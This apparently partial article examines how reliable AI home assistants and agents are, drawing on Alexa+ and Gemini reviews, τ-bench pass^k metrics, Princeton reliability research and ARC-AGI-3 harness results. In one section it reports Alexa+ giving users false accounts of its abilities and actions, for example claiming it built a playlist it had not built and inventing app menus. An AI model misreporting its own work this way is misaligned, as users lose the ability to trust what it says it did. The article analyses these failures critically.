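The delays have shortened as well. In autumn 2025 Tuohy found that lights and thermostats responded fast enough, but she waited more than ten seconds for the weather or a song. In the year-long test, general questions and timers took 10 to 15 seconds at the start and 3 to 5 seconds at the end. A reader who commented on mobiFlip's review said that after about five weeks responses felt nearly as quick as before the upgrade.

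In her December article about her coffee, Tuohy mentions that she had named Alexa+ her smart-home software of the year. In *Grading Alexa+ on a Curve*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler says he had read about a dozen reviews that called the new assistant an upgrade, while nearly everything in them suggested a downgrade. But a reviewer can reasonably value the wider range of requests more than she minds the lost reliability, and someone who only wants coffee can reasonably disagree, even if they agree about every fact.

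### How one home differs from the next

Device names are an obvious difference between homes. Engadget's *5 cool Amazon Echo Show features you shouldn't overlook* mentions guests who don't know that the lamp in the corner is called "Living Room Plug 2". The language model can't identify the lamp either, unless something in its context connects that name with the corner. Wroclawski's phrase "light over the sink" was close to "the kitchen sink light", which is what he used to call it. If the light had been named something like "Plug 2", his sentence would have had nothing to match.

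Old entries in the app also cause trouble. If a household replaces its hall lamp but never deletes the old one from the app, the model receives a list with two hall lamps and may send the command to the one that was thrown away. The woman in the year-long test eventually deleted old routines and duplicate devices and rebuilt her smart home from scratch, which took months. Her home then worked much better, but Amazon was improving Alexa+ during the same months, so no one can say how much of the gain came from her work. She could have found out by cleaning up the entries for one floor first and comparing it with the other.

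Wroclawski, who owns more than 70 connected devices, had a good experience with Alexa+, which is evidence against a mobiFlip reader's suggestion that it does better in simple homes. Clutter may matter more than size, but neither home is enough to settle the question. Wroclawski cleaned up his set-up too, but he did so because he already liked the new assistant.

Pogue's Spotify account shows how much can depend on a customer's subscriptions. Alexa+ also repeatedly told him that he needed to pay for Ring and Audible features he was already paying for. Nobody would have discovered this fault in a home without those services.

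Other people in the room can also affect what Alexa+ does. After replying, Alexa+ can keep listening for a follow-up, so the user doesn't have to repeat its name. A reviewer for Notebookcheck set a cooking timer this way while chatting with family, and later found that Alexa+ had deleted it, apparently because it had picked up part of the conversation. A cook who lives alone would be much less likely to have this problem.

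The kind of failure also varies between homes. mobiFlip's reviewer asked Alexa+ to set a particular lamp to a particular brightness, and it tried to turn up the heating. By autumn 2025, Alexa+ had often failed to do what Tuohy asked in her home, but it had never done something else instead, which makes her home the safer of the two even if the failure rates are the same.

What an assistant can do in a home can also change without the owner doing anything. When Wroclawski set up Alexa+, it didn't recognise the motorised curtain in his kitchen, although he had added the curtain to the app. Weeks later it suddenly did. Apple's Siri had controlled the curtain all along. A trial in the first week would have correctly shown that Alexa+ didn't recognise the curtain, but that result would have been out of date some weeks later.

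### Why complaints don't give a failure rate

Amazon told Tuohy in July 2025 that Alexa+ was in "many millions" of homes. Suppose it is in ten million homes and 1% of them have a persistent fault. If one in a hundred affected customers complains online, there will be 1,000 complaints. There will also be 1,000 if 10% of the homes have the fault but only one in a thousand affected customers complains. Someone reading the forums would see the same number of complaints in both cases, even though the failure rate is ten times higher in the second.

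Articles that collect complaints can also be out of date. BGR's *4 Reasons Why Alexa+ Is Actually Worth Paying For In 2026* (2026) reports that some users found Alexa+ ignored compatible devices or turned on the bedroom lights instead of the living room lights. It adds that some of the problems date from early access, which ended in the United States in February 2026. Old complaints stay online after the company has fixed the fault, and customers seldom return to a forum to report the fix.

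Reviewers are more careful, but they aren't typical customers, because they own unusual numbers of gadgets and go looking for new features. They also disagree. Engadget's *Alexa+ preview* reports few actual bugs after the first day or two, while Tuohy was struggling with her fan during the same early-access period. An average of the two would cover only two homes, neither chosen at random.

Reviews are much better at showing that a particular fault exists, and sometimes at finding its cause. According to Fortune (2025), some Alexa-powered gadgets stopped working in Amazon's pre-launch tests of the switch to generative AI. The company can find a fault like this by testing the gadget. A fault that occurs only when a particular gadget, an old routine and a lapsed subscription are present together is much harder to find in a laboratory, because somebody has to think of the combination first.

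### Gemini for Home

Google began trying out Gemini for Home, its own replacement assistant, on existing speakers in late 2025 and released a speaker designed for it in mid-2026. Google's Kattukaran set a standard of ten out of ten for simple commands. Ten successes in a row would not show that the assistant meets that standard, because a product that works 95% of the time has about a 60% chance of handling ten requests without a failure.

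Reviewers of the new speaker mostly give impressions, which are fairly good. Aly (2026), in *Google Home Speaker (2026) review*, praises its "rewarding voice controls". BGR's *Google Home Speaker Review*, written after a couple of weeks with the speaker, calls it solid, dependable and slow. HotHardware's *Google Home Speaker (2026) Review* (2026), based on a few days of use, calls Gemini a big improvement on the old Google Assistant but warns that it can still hallucinate, or state false things.

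In 2025, before the new speaker came out, Tuohy had tested one of Gemini for Home's more ambitious features, which writes descriptions of what Google's Nest cameras record. She found the descriptions from her home "wildly inaccurate". She tested an early version, so the feature may perform differently now.

Android Authority's *I upgraded to Gemini for Google Home, but I almost regret it* (2026) shows why even a satisfied user may not know whether the assistant has worked. The reviewer asked an ageing Google Home Mini how long to blanch broccoli before putting it in the air fryer. The speaker registered "air fryer" as "Air France", but Gemini still gave sensible advice, where the old Assistant would probably have failed to answer. When the reviewer repeated the question days later, the speaker got every word right and Gemini gave a completely different answer. The reviewer guesses that Gemini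 had ignored "Air France" the first time and given general blanching instructions, which didn't quite answer the question.

Without a screen, nothing had revealed the mistake. The new speaker may make fewer such mistakes, since Engadget's *Google Home Speaker review* reports that its microphones pick up a voice across the room and over music. The same assistant may therefore be more reliable in a home with newer hardware.

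### Asking the assistant what it can do

A customer might hope to avoid all this trial and error by asking the assistant. Amazon's principle of "no dead ends" seems to have taken hold, since T3's *I’ve been using Alexa+ for two weeks* confirms that the old "I'm not quite sure how to answer that" has gone. Its reviewer was delighted. But the old refusal also told the customer to stop trying, and what Alexa+ tells her about its own abilities is often wrong:

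| What Alexa+ told the user | What the user found |
|---|---|
| It couldn't make coffee (Tuohy) | It started the machine when she reworded the request |
| It couldn't run routines on demand (Tuohy) | It had run one the day before |
| The history of commands was under "More" and then "Activity" in the app (Pogue) | The app had no such buttons |
| It had created a new playlist of Broadway opening numbers (Pogue) | The feature didn't work with Spotify, and a closing number played |
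| He needed a Ring subscription (Pogue) | He had one |

Customers who believe the first two statements will give up on something that works, and if they believe the fourth, they will waste time on something that doesn't.

A language model produces a sentence about its own abilities in the same way as any other sentence. If its context doesn't contain an accurate list of what the product can do in this home, the model falls back on its training. "I can't actually make coffee" is a very natural thing for a chatbot to say, and for most chatbots it is true. The instructions for the app may have been right for an earlier version. (These are guesses, since Amazon hasn't explained the errors.)

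Pogue asks why Alexa+ didn't tell him that requesting songs requires a paid Spotify account. Doing so doesn't require a language model. A fixed rule could check the account and give the reason, as Assist's error messages do. In Pogue's case, the rule would have wrongly reported a free account, but he would have known at once where to look for the problem.

Even a correct answer from the assistant may not predict what it will do with the same information. When Wroclawski tried to order an Uber, Alexa+ got his home address wrong, but it gave the right one when he then asked for it.

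In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether language models can predict their own success on 1,140 short programming tasks. They asked each model for the probability that it would solve a task, and separately had it attempt the task. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most tended to give higher probabilities to the tasks they went on to solve.

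Ranking tasks by how likely a model is to solve them and estimating its chance of success on each one are different skills. Suppose a model gives a 95% chance of success to every task it will solve and 90% to every task it will fail. It ranks the tasks perfectly, but a customer who is told "90%" will expect success on tasks that the model always fails.

In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered the models nine tasks in a row as paid contracts. A model could decline a contract or accept it, gaining a dollar if it succeeded and losing a dollar if it failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per offer. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour as its failures accumulated,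 and its profit stayed near zero. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 came to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious but no better at predicting which tasks it could solve.

The third experiment used longer programming jobs, in which a model could make up to 70 tool calls. The researchers asked for a new estimate after each call and expected the estimates to improve as the model gathered information about the job. Most models' estimates didn't improve, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

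Studies of how well models judge their own knowledge, rather than their abilities, are somewhat more encouraging. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) found that 20 early models could recognise the limits of their knowledge to some extent, though considerably less well than people can. *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (Prato, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could list everything they knew about particular topics, and concluded that all the models tested, once large enough, had a sense of how much they knew.

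Newer models may predict their own success better, and Barkan and colleagues warn that this ability could improve quickly. But while success on a programming task depends mostly on the model, a home assistant's success also depends on the curtain motor, the Spotify account and the name of the lamp. Even a model that predicted its own abilities perfectly would still have been wrong about Pogue's music, because the record of his account was wrong.

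When an action is low-stakes and easy to reverse, the assistant can test it instead of predicting whether it will work. On her first day with Alexa+, Tuohy asked for an evening routine that would dim the lights, play music and adjust the thermostat. Alexa+ built the routine and offered to test it. The test worked, and the routine ran at six o'clock as planned. The test gave her better evidence than any assurance from the assistant could have, but people would not want to test an Uber booking this way.

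## The same task attempted many times

Tuohy tried her bathroom fan a dozen times, but she couldn't keep everything else the same. Researchers can control those other conditions, and since 2024 several groups have run AI agents on the same tasks repeatedly.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. In the blog post *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write that they did the study because the AI industry lacks good tools for measuring reliability, or even a good definition of it.

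The researchers used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that an agent answers by searching the web, reading files and running code. In τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench"), the agent serves an airline's customers and can change their bookings. The researchers planned to run every task five times under identical conditions and then change one thing at a time. They reworded each task in five ways, made the agent's tools fail at random, and changed the format of its data, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task they asked the agent how confident it was.

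Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but the overall reliability score rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Most agents coped well with broken tools and altered formats but did worse at getting the same result twice. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a large model has more ways to approach a task, so its attempts vary more.

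Newer models' stated confidence is also closer to their actual success rate, but for many it is still a poor indicator of which tasks they got wrong. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* compares every success with every failure and reports how often the agent was more confident about the success. Guessing would give 50%, and the 15 agents score between 54% and 75%.

### A sad customer with a water bottle

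τ-bench originally covered a shop as well as an airline. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, developed it at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. In one of their tasks, a language model plays Mei Davis, a shopper who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these things, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. Her instructions add that she is "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

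The agent has the shop's written policy and a set of commands for reading and changing orders. When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the only correct outcome, in which the water bottle is returned and nothing else changes. The program also checks that the agent mentioned both sums, $54.04 and $41.64, but how the conversation got there doesn't affect the result.

The software generates the customer's lines by sampling, so she words the same request differently on each attempt, as a real customer might if she called again on another day.

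Yao and colleagues proposed a measure called pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. Programmers already used pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For a task that works half the time, pass@8 is 99.6% and pass^8 is 0.4%. Pass@8 is useful to a programmer who can test eight versions of a program and keep one that works, but a shop with eight customers who all want the same thing needs every attempt to succeed, which is what pass^8 measures.

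If an agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to pick *k* successes divided by the number of ways to pick *k* attempts:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

For example, suppose an agent succeeds in three of four attempts and we want to estimate pass^2. Four attempts make six pairs, and both attempts succeed in three of those pairs, so the estimate is 50%.

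OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 experiments, completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of completing the same task on all eight attempts, was below 25%. That is a serious failing for a shop. But if every task had had the same 61% chance, pass^8 would have been only about 2%. GPT-4o must have completed some tasks nearly every time and others rarely, so someone who knew which tasks those were could have predicted its behaviour much better than the average suggests.

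### What an average of 90% can mean

Three agents with the same average can differ greatly over eight attempts, assuming that the result of one attempt doesn't affect the next:

| How the successes fall | Average | All eight succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 90% | 43% |
| Half the tasks always succeed, half succeed 80% of the time | 90% | 58% |
| Nine tasks in ten always succeed, one never does | 90% | 90% |

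The first figure is 0.9 to the eighth power, or about 43%. In the second row, half the tasks contribute 100% and the other half contribute 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17%, which average to about 58%.

All three agents complete about 90% of the tasks when each task is attempted once. Repeated attempts would show which tasks the third agent never completes, and the developer could tell customers not to use it for those. The first agent has no tasks that it always fails, so repeated attempts would not give the developer a similar list.

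The Princeton researchers measure this with a score called outcome consistency. If an agent completes a task in a fraction *p* of its attempts, the task scores (2*p* − 1)². This is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds exactly half the time. (The preprint's formula was wrong and gave zero to every task with mixed results, which four readers pointed out.)

An agent that always fails therefore counts as perfectly consistent. One agent in the tracker is right only 17% of the time but has an outcome consistency of 0.80, close to the 0.83 of the agent ranked first for reliability. The researchers' GAIA agent also failed every task involving a certain type of spreadsheet until they fixed the cause, a missing piece of software.

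### Did reliability rise with capability?

How reliable a model is across repeated attempts depends on whether constant failure counts as reliability. Two of the tracker's pages, Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, give results for an OpenAI model and a successor. Accuracy rose from 60.3% to 79.5%, while outcome consistency rose only from 0.795 to 0.829.

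There were 26 tasks. (The airline test originally had 50, but Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 in which other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answers in the answer key.) With so few tasks, it is possible to work backwards from the published figures to the results behind them. The figures for both models match three attempts at each task exactly, and can't come from the five that the paper describes. They imply the following:

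| Result of three attempts | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded every time | 12 or 13 tasks | 18 or 19 tasks |
| Mixed | 6 tasks | 5 tasks |
| Failed every time | 7 or 8 tasks | 2 or 3 tasks |

The share of tasks that succeeded in all three attempts rose from about half to about 70%, which is a large improvement for an airline's customers. But the number of tasks with mixed results hardly changed. For about one task in five, the developer can still say only that the agent sometimes succeeds.

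These are small numbers, and three attempts are too few to show that a task always succeeds. A task that succeeds 90% of the time has a 73% chance of succeeding in all three, so some of the tasks in the top row probably fail sometimes.

Results are worse on GAIA, where the tracker shows GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to be no more reliable than their predecessors. GPT-5.5's overall consistency score, which also covers the steps an agent takes and the computing it uses, is 0.84 on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. An airline agent on τ-bench chooses from a short list of commands, whereas a web search on GAIA can start almost anywhere. When people ask an assistant for anything from a lamp to a holiday plan, the lamp requests presumably resemble τ-bench tasks and the holiday requests resemble GAIA tasks.

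Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect model would not need separate tests of reliability, because a model that is always right is also always consistent, but they point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They also expect researchers to keep writing harder tests as models improve. Stronger models have come out since they finished, so some of these 26 tasks may no longer be difficult, though a customer's own request may still be.

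### Asking out loud

The airline tasks above are carried out in writing, but people talk to home assistants. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turned 278 τ-bench tasks into simulated phone calls and tested voice models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on them. These models process speech directly, while Alexa+ turns it into text first. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in writing. The voice models completed 31% to 51% when the caller had an American accent and a quiet line, and 26% to 38% with varied accents, background noise and interruptions.

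The effect of an accent depended on the product. On the shop tasks, varied accents cut the xAI model's score from 48% to 30% but lowered Google's 45% by only about one percentage point. A customer whose accent wasn't tested can't tell from these results which product would suit her. The voices were synthetic, so Ray and colleagues call the accent results indicative only.

Each of these scores counts a single attempt per task, so they don't measure pass^8. The researchers did run every shop task twice, however. Pooling both runs moved the range for clear calls from 45–71% to 42–68%, although the models were the same.

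Voice models have improved quickly. Sierra reports that the best score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, when xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast took the lead. But BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads* reports 52.1% for the same model, from a run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Both figures seem to be for noisy calls. Neither source explains the 15-point gap, but Sierra and Artificial Analysis may have set up the model or the simulated caller differently. Newer tests are broader. *DuplexWorld* (2026), for example, covers navigation as well as five kinds of business conversation.

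### Why the same request gets different replies

Sampling explains much of the variation between attempts, but the Princeton researchers switched it off wherever a model allowed this. They set the "temperature", which controls how random the draw is, to zero. Results still varied. (Reasoning models don't let outsiders change the setting, so those ran as usual.)

In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced the remaining variation mainly to the changing load on the server, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025). A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how many people are using the service at that moment.

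Batch size matters because computers round. For example, a calculator that keeps only three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would leave it at 1,000 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008 and round this to 1,010, so the order of addition changes the answer. A language model's arithmetic is far more precise, but it involves an enormous number of additions, and the software may group them differently for different batch sizes.

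The resulting differences are tiny, but when two pieces of text are almost equally probable, they can change which one ranks first. Everything after that piece may then differ too.

In the company's experiment, 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs, according to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026). When its engineers made the arithmetic independent of batch size, all the outputs matched. Morph, which sells software for editing code, puts the overhead at about 34%. Developers can therefore have repeatable replies if they will pay for them, and nothing has to be broken for replies to vary. (Server faults are a separate problem.)

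Repeatability is very useful to an engineer looking for a bug, because she can reproduce the failure. It helps the buyer with the coffee machine less, because her words and context change from morning to morning and a repeatable reply can be wrong every time.

### Rewording the request

Rewording a task can lower an agent's accuracy even when the meaning stays the same. To test this, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase each task, then divided an agent's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the originals. Averaged over both sets of tasks, the ratios in the tracker range from 0.76 to 0.96. An agent with a ratio of 0.76 that completes 50 of 100 tasks in the original wording would complete about 38 of the paraphrases.

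On the airline tasks, the ratio improved from 0.87 for GPT-5.2 to 1.00 for GPT-5.5, but it compares averages. If rewording makes five tasks fail and another five succeed, the ratio is still 1.00, even though customers with the first five tasks get a worse result.

Part of the measured effect may come from the scoring. Many tests use a simple program to extract the answer from a model's reply. If the program looks for "(B)" and a rephrased question leads the model to write "the second option", the program marks a correct answer wrong. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compared such programs with a language model acting as judge, across six datasets. Scores varied much less under the judge and were higher on average. The paper concludes that the sensitivity found in earlier work is largely an artefact of rigid scoring, and that well-designed scoring programs give similarly stable results.

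But model judges have a similar weakness. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that their scores shift with small changes to their instructions, such as listing the possible grades in a different order. The problem is common enough that *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) presents a benchmark for it.

The argument about scoring is weaker for agents that take actions. In τ-bench, the main check is whether the agent changed the right order in the database, and a more flexible grader wouldn't change that result. The check on amounts is rigid, since the agent's reply must contain exact characters such as "54.04". For voice, Ray and colleagues replaced this check with a language model, because people say amounts in many ways. But some products also require exact output. A lamp accepts only commands in the correct form, so if rewording a request leads the model to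 write the command incorrectly, the lamp stays off and the product has failed the user.

### People are inconsistent too

A shop assistant who follows a returns policy correctly on Monday may get it wrong on Friday afternoon. It seems unfair to require a machine to succeed eight times out of eight if people wouldn't manage it either.

The objection is reasonable, but nobody seems to have made the comparison that would settle it. Rabanser and colleagues compare models only with one another. A fair test would give experienced clerks the same simulated customers, policy and database as the agent, and check their results with the same program. Each clerk would repeat each task several times, waiting enough weeks between attempts to forget it. Clerks could hand a difficult customer to a colleague, as τ-bench agents can.

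The test would also have to compare clerks with each other. Twenty clerks in a shop have different weaknesses, so a customer whom one clerk can't help can ring back and try another. If one model answers every call and reliably mishandles some kind of request, ringing back won't help. A model could therefore be more consistent than any single clerk and still leave some customers worse off.

The voice study offers a little evidence of how consistent people are, though it comes from raters rather than clerks. Two raters independently classified the causes of 91 failed calls and at first agreed on 84% of them. They resolved the rest through discussion. GPT-5.5's results on the airline tasks imply that two attempts at the same task gave the same outcome about 87% of the time. The tasks are too different for these figures to show who is more consistent.

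If the clerks did worse than the agent, that would be a reason to use the agent, but the developer still couldn't say which requests it will get wrong. Employers can't predict new clerks' mistakes either, which is one reason they hire them on probation.

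## How the software around a model changes what it can do

A model's test score depends partly on its harness, the software around it. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for the model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

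### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small video games that ARC Prize's staff invented. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells her what the keys do or how to win, so she has to find out by playing, then use what she has learned on later, harder levels.

The benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that ten members of the public tried each game and that people can solve all of them. A model's score on each level is the number of moves a typical successful human player needed divided by the number the model needed, with the result squared. If the person took 10 moves and the model takes 20, the model gets (10/20)², or 25%. If it takes 40, it gets about 6%. Later levels count for more, and the final score is an average over all the games. When the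 benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%.

### What the model could remember

A game can take hundreds of moves, and the software sends the model a new request for each one. The model has no memory of its own between requests, so it can use only what the software puts in its context.

ARC Prize's Standard harness works the same way for every company's models. The model can write notes, which the harness carries forward. If Astra works out that clicking a red square rotates a bar but leaves this out of its notes, it may have to rediscover the rule a few moves later.

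The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's reasoning from earlier moves. OpenAI hides this reasoning from outsiders, including ARC Prize. When the conversation gets too long, the harness replaces it with a summary, a process engineers call compaction.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings for how much it reasons before replying:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
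|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra's reasoning setting hardly affected its score. With the Standard harness, the setting mattered a great deal, though more reasoning didn't always help, since Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so a difference as small as that between 98.6% and 99.9% could be luck. But Astra scored about 36 points or more higher with the Provider Adapter at all six settings. The Provider Adapter also cost less, at $18,817 for the 99.9% run compared with $26,098 for the Standard harness's 62.7% run.

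OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company went through records of Sol's play to see why it did so badly. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. When OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

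### Which score is the comparable one

ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the score for comparing this model with others because every model gets the same minimal interface. Another reason is that the foundation wants to know how close AI is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It thinks a system with that ability should be able to decide for itself what is worth writing down.

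A harness can also contain some of the intelligence that the test is meant to measure. To show this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves. In a less extreme case, the foundation hired researchers to write harnesses when the researchers had seen only three of the public games. With one of these, the Duke harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another, evidently because the researchers' strategies suited only some games.

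OpenAI thinks the Standard harness limits its models' performance. The company trains them to use their earlier reasoning, and it keeps that reasoning in ChatGPT and in its coding assistant, Codex. A test that discards that reasoning therefore puts the model in conditions that users of those products don't encounter. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. In a footnote, OpenAI says it changed two settings to match real use, and that neither change specifically targets the benchmark.

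Critics objected mainly to a table in the same announcement, which compares Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site had repeated this comparison, and gives the like-for-like figures as 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still an enormous jump. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports another complaint, that rival developers have no access to the adapter. TNW says that any developer can use the adapter's features. Both are probably right, because OpenAI's paying customers can turn the features on, but Anthropic can't run Claude through them.

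François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, had already accepted much of OpenAI's case in July. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but allows general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

OpenAI is right that using the same harness for every model isn't automatically fair. Discarding earlier reasoning hurts a model that has learned to rely on it more than one that has learned to keep thorough notes. But that doesn't make it fair to compare Astra's 99.9% with a score another model earned without such help. ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of result, with labels. For ChatGPT users, the higher score is probably the better guide to how Astra would handle such games, because ChatGPT has the same two settings turned on.

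### From a puzzle score to a product

A model can fail a test because the harness doesn't suit it. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% with ARC Prize's harness, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The chip company NVIDIA then ran the same model inside its own agent, with a lasting memory and a supervisor program that steps in when the agent gets stuck. It scored 100%, completing all 183 levels of the public games.

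NVIDIA warns that this was not a controlled comparison. Its test used a different reasoning setting and the public games, whereas ARC Prize's figure comes from 55 private games. ARC Prize's paper says the private set is harder, but its current testing policy says the public set is. The 70-point difference therefore doesn't measure what the agent contributed. NVIDIA's result does show that Opus 5 can finish these games with suitable software and without being told the rules, which nobody could have learned from the 30% score.

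A successful result also may not apply to another product that shares only the model. Suppose a company builds a kitchen assistant on Astra and, to keep replies fast and cheap, sends it only the last few minutes of conversation. A customer asks for "the coffee we made on Sunday". Astra may be able to find Sunday's recipe in a long history, but it never receives that history. The 99.9% figure would not reveal this problem, so the company would have to test its own assistant.

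The task changes as well as the software. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games are closed-ended and deterministic, meaning that the same move in the same position always has the same effect. Actions in a kitchen have less predictable effects. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model impressive but says that nobody yet knows how robust its skill at modelling unfamiliar situations is. He has long criticised the AI industry's claims, but some evidence supports his caution. Opus 5 had quadrupled the record on ARC-AGI-3, yet it only tied with two other models on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. TNW reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor on a test of banking support run by the company Artificial Analysis.

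### Searching for the best set-up

Elicitation is the search for prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's best performance. Each result establishes a minimum for what the model can do. From the Standard run alone, ARC Prize would have known only that Astra could score at least 62.7% on these games, but the Provider Adapter run showed that it could score at least 99.9%.

Developers can't try every possible set-up because there are too many. For example, six reasoning settings, three ways of handling memory, five sets of tools and twenty wordings of the instructions make 1,800 combinations. At $20,000 a run, which is near the low end of what ARC Prize spent on Astra, testing them all would cost $36 million. The limit of twenty wordings is also arbitrary, since there is always another way to write the instructions. Some harnesses even rewrite their own instructions. *Continual Harness*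 describes one that revises its prompt and adds reusable skills while the model plays a game, so the set-up at the end isn't the one the developer started with.

Adding features to the software around a model does not always raise its score. One of the winning entries in a round of this year's ARC-AGI-3 competition got its best score with all its extra features switched off, according to ARC Prize (2026). Its author also found that results on the public games were a poor guide to the official ranking. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a harness with memory and the ability to run code that scored 5.2% in May, three days before another entry reached 63.1%. The two may have used different models, so the gap is weak evidence about which features work, but memory and code were not enough on their own for a high score.

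A perfect score on a test would end the search for a better prompt for that test, and Astra has come close to one here. But tasks like planning a holiday have no perfect score, and when a model does badly at one, nobody can prove that a better prompt doesn't exist. Developers stop looking when they run out of time or money. For example, ARC Prize tested Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 at only one reasoning setting because it had little time before release.

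OpenAI reports the highest score at any reasoning setting, which also slightly overstates the model's performance, because the highest of six runs will tend to include some good luck even if all six settings are equally good. The effect can't be large for Astra with the Provider Adapter, because its lowest score was 96.7%. But on a test where scores vary by ten points from run to run, a customer who uses the best-scoring set-up should expect to score noticeably below the published figure.

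### An ability found after release

In 2022, two years after OpenAI released GPT-3, researchers at what is now Google DeepMind found that large language models became better at arithmetic and reasoning problems if the prompt included examples with the working written out. The improvement required a different prompt but no further training. Amazon's engineers later found this technique, called chain of thought, too slow for Alexa+.

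Suppose a baker makes 3 trays of 12 rolls and sells 20. A model that answers immediately has to get from the question to "16" in a single step. If it first writes "3 × 12 = 36", it then only has to subtract 20.

In 2021, a developer might have tested GPT-3 thoroughly with the prompts of the day and concluded that it couldn't solve a certain kind of word problem. That would have been correct for those prompts, but the model could solve some of the problems with a prompting technique introduced later. Customers who had already tried and given up had no reason to try again until they heard about the new technique.

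According to the benchmark's paper, chain of thought began as an outside harness around GPT-3. OpenAI then built the idea into o1, a model that reasons before answering without a special prompt. ARC Prize expects the best of today's harnesses to be built into models too. If that happens, the Standard harness will matter less for later models, because they will have learned to do what the extra software does now.

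### Forecasting from training

Developers can use a model's size and training to forecast its average error in predicting text, but they can't forecast its abilities as well, so they have more need to search. A common measure of this error is perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is, on average, the same as if it were guessing among eight equally likely pieces. OpenAI recently published the perplexity of its models over time and proposed it as a measure of progress, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #197*. But a customer who knows that perplexity is forecast to fall from 8 to 7 still can't tell whether the next model will be able to run her coffee machine.

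*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models did little better than guessing and larger ones suddenly did well. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. GPT-3's sudden improvement at three-digit sums looks like an example.

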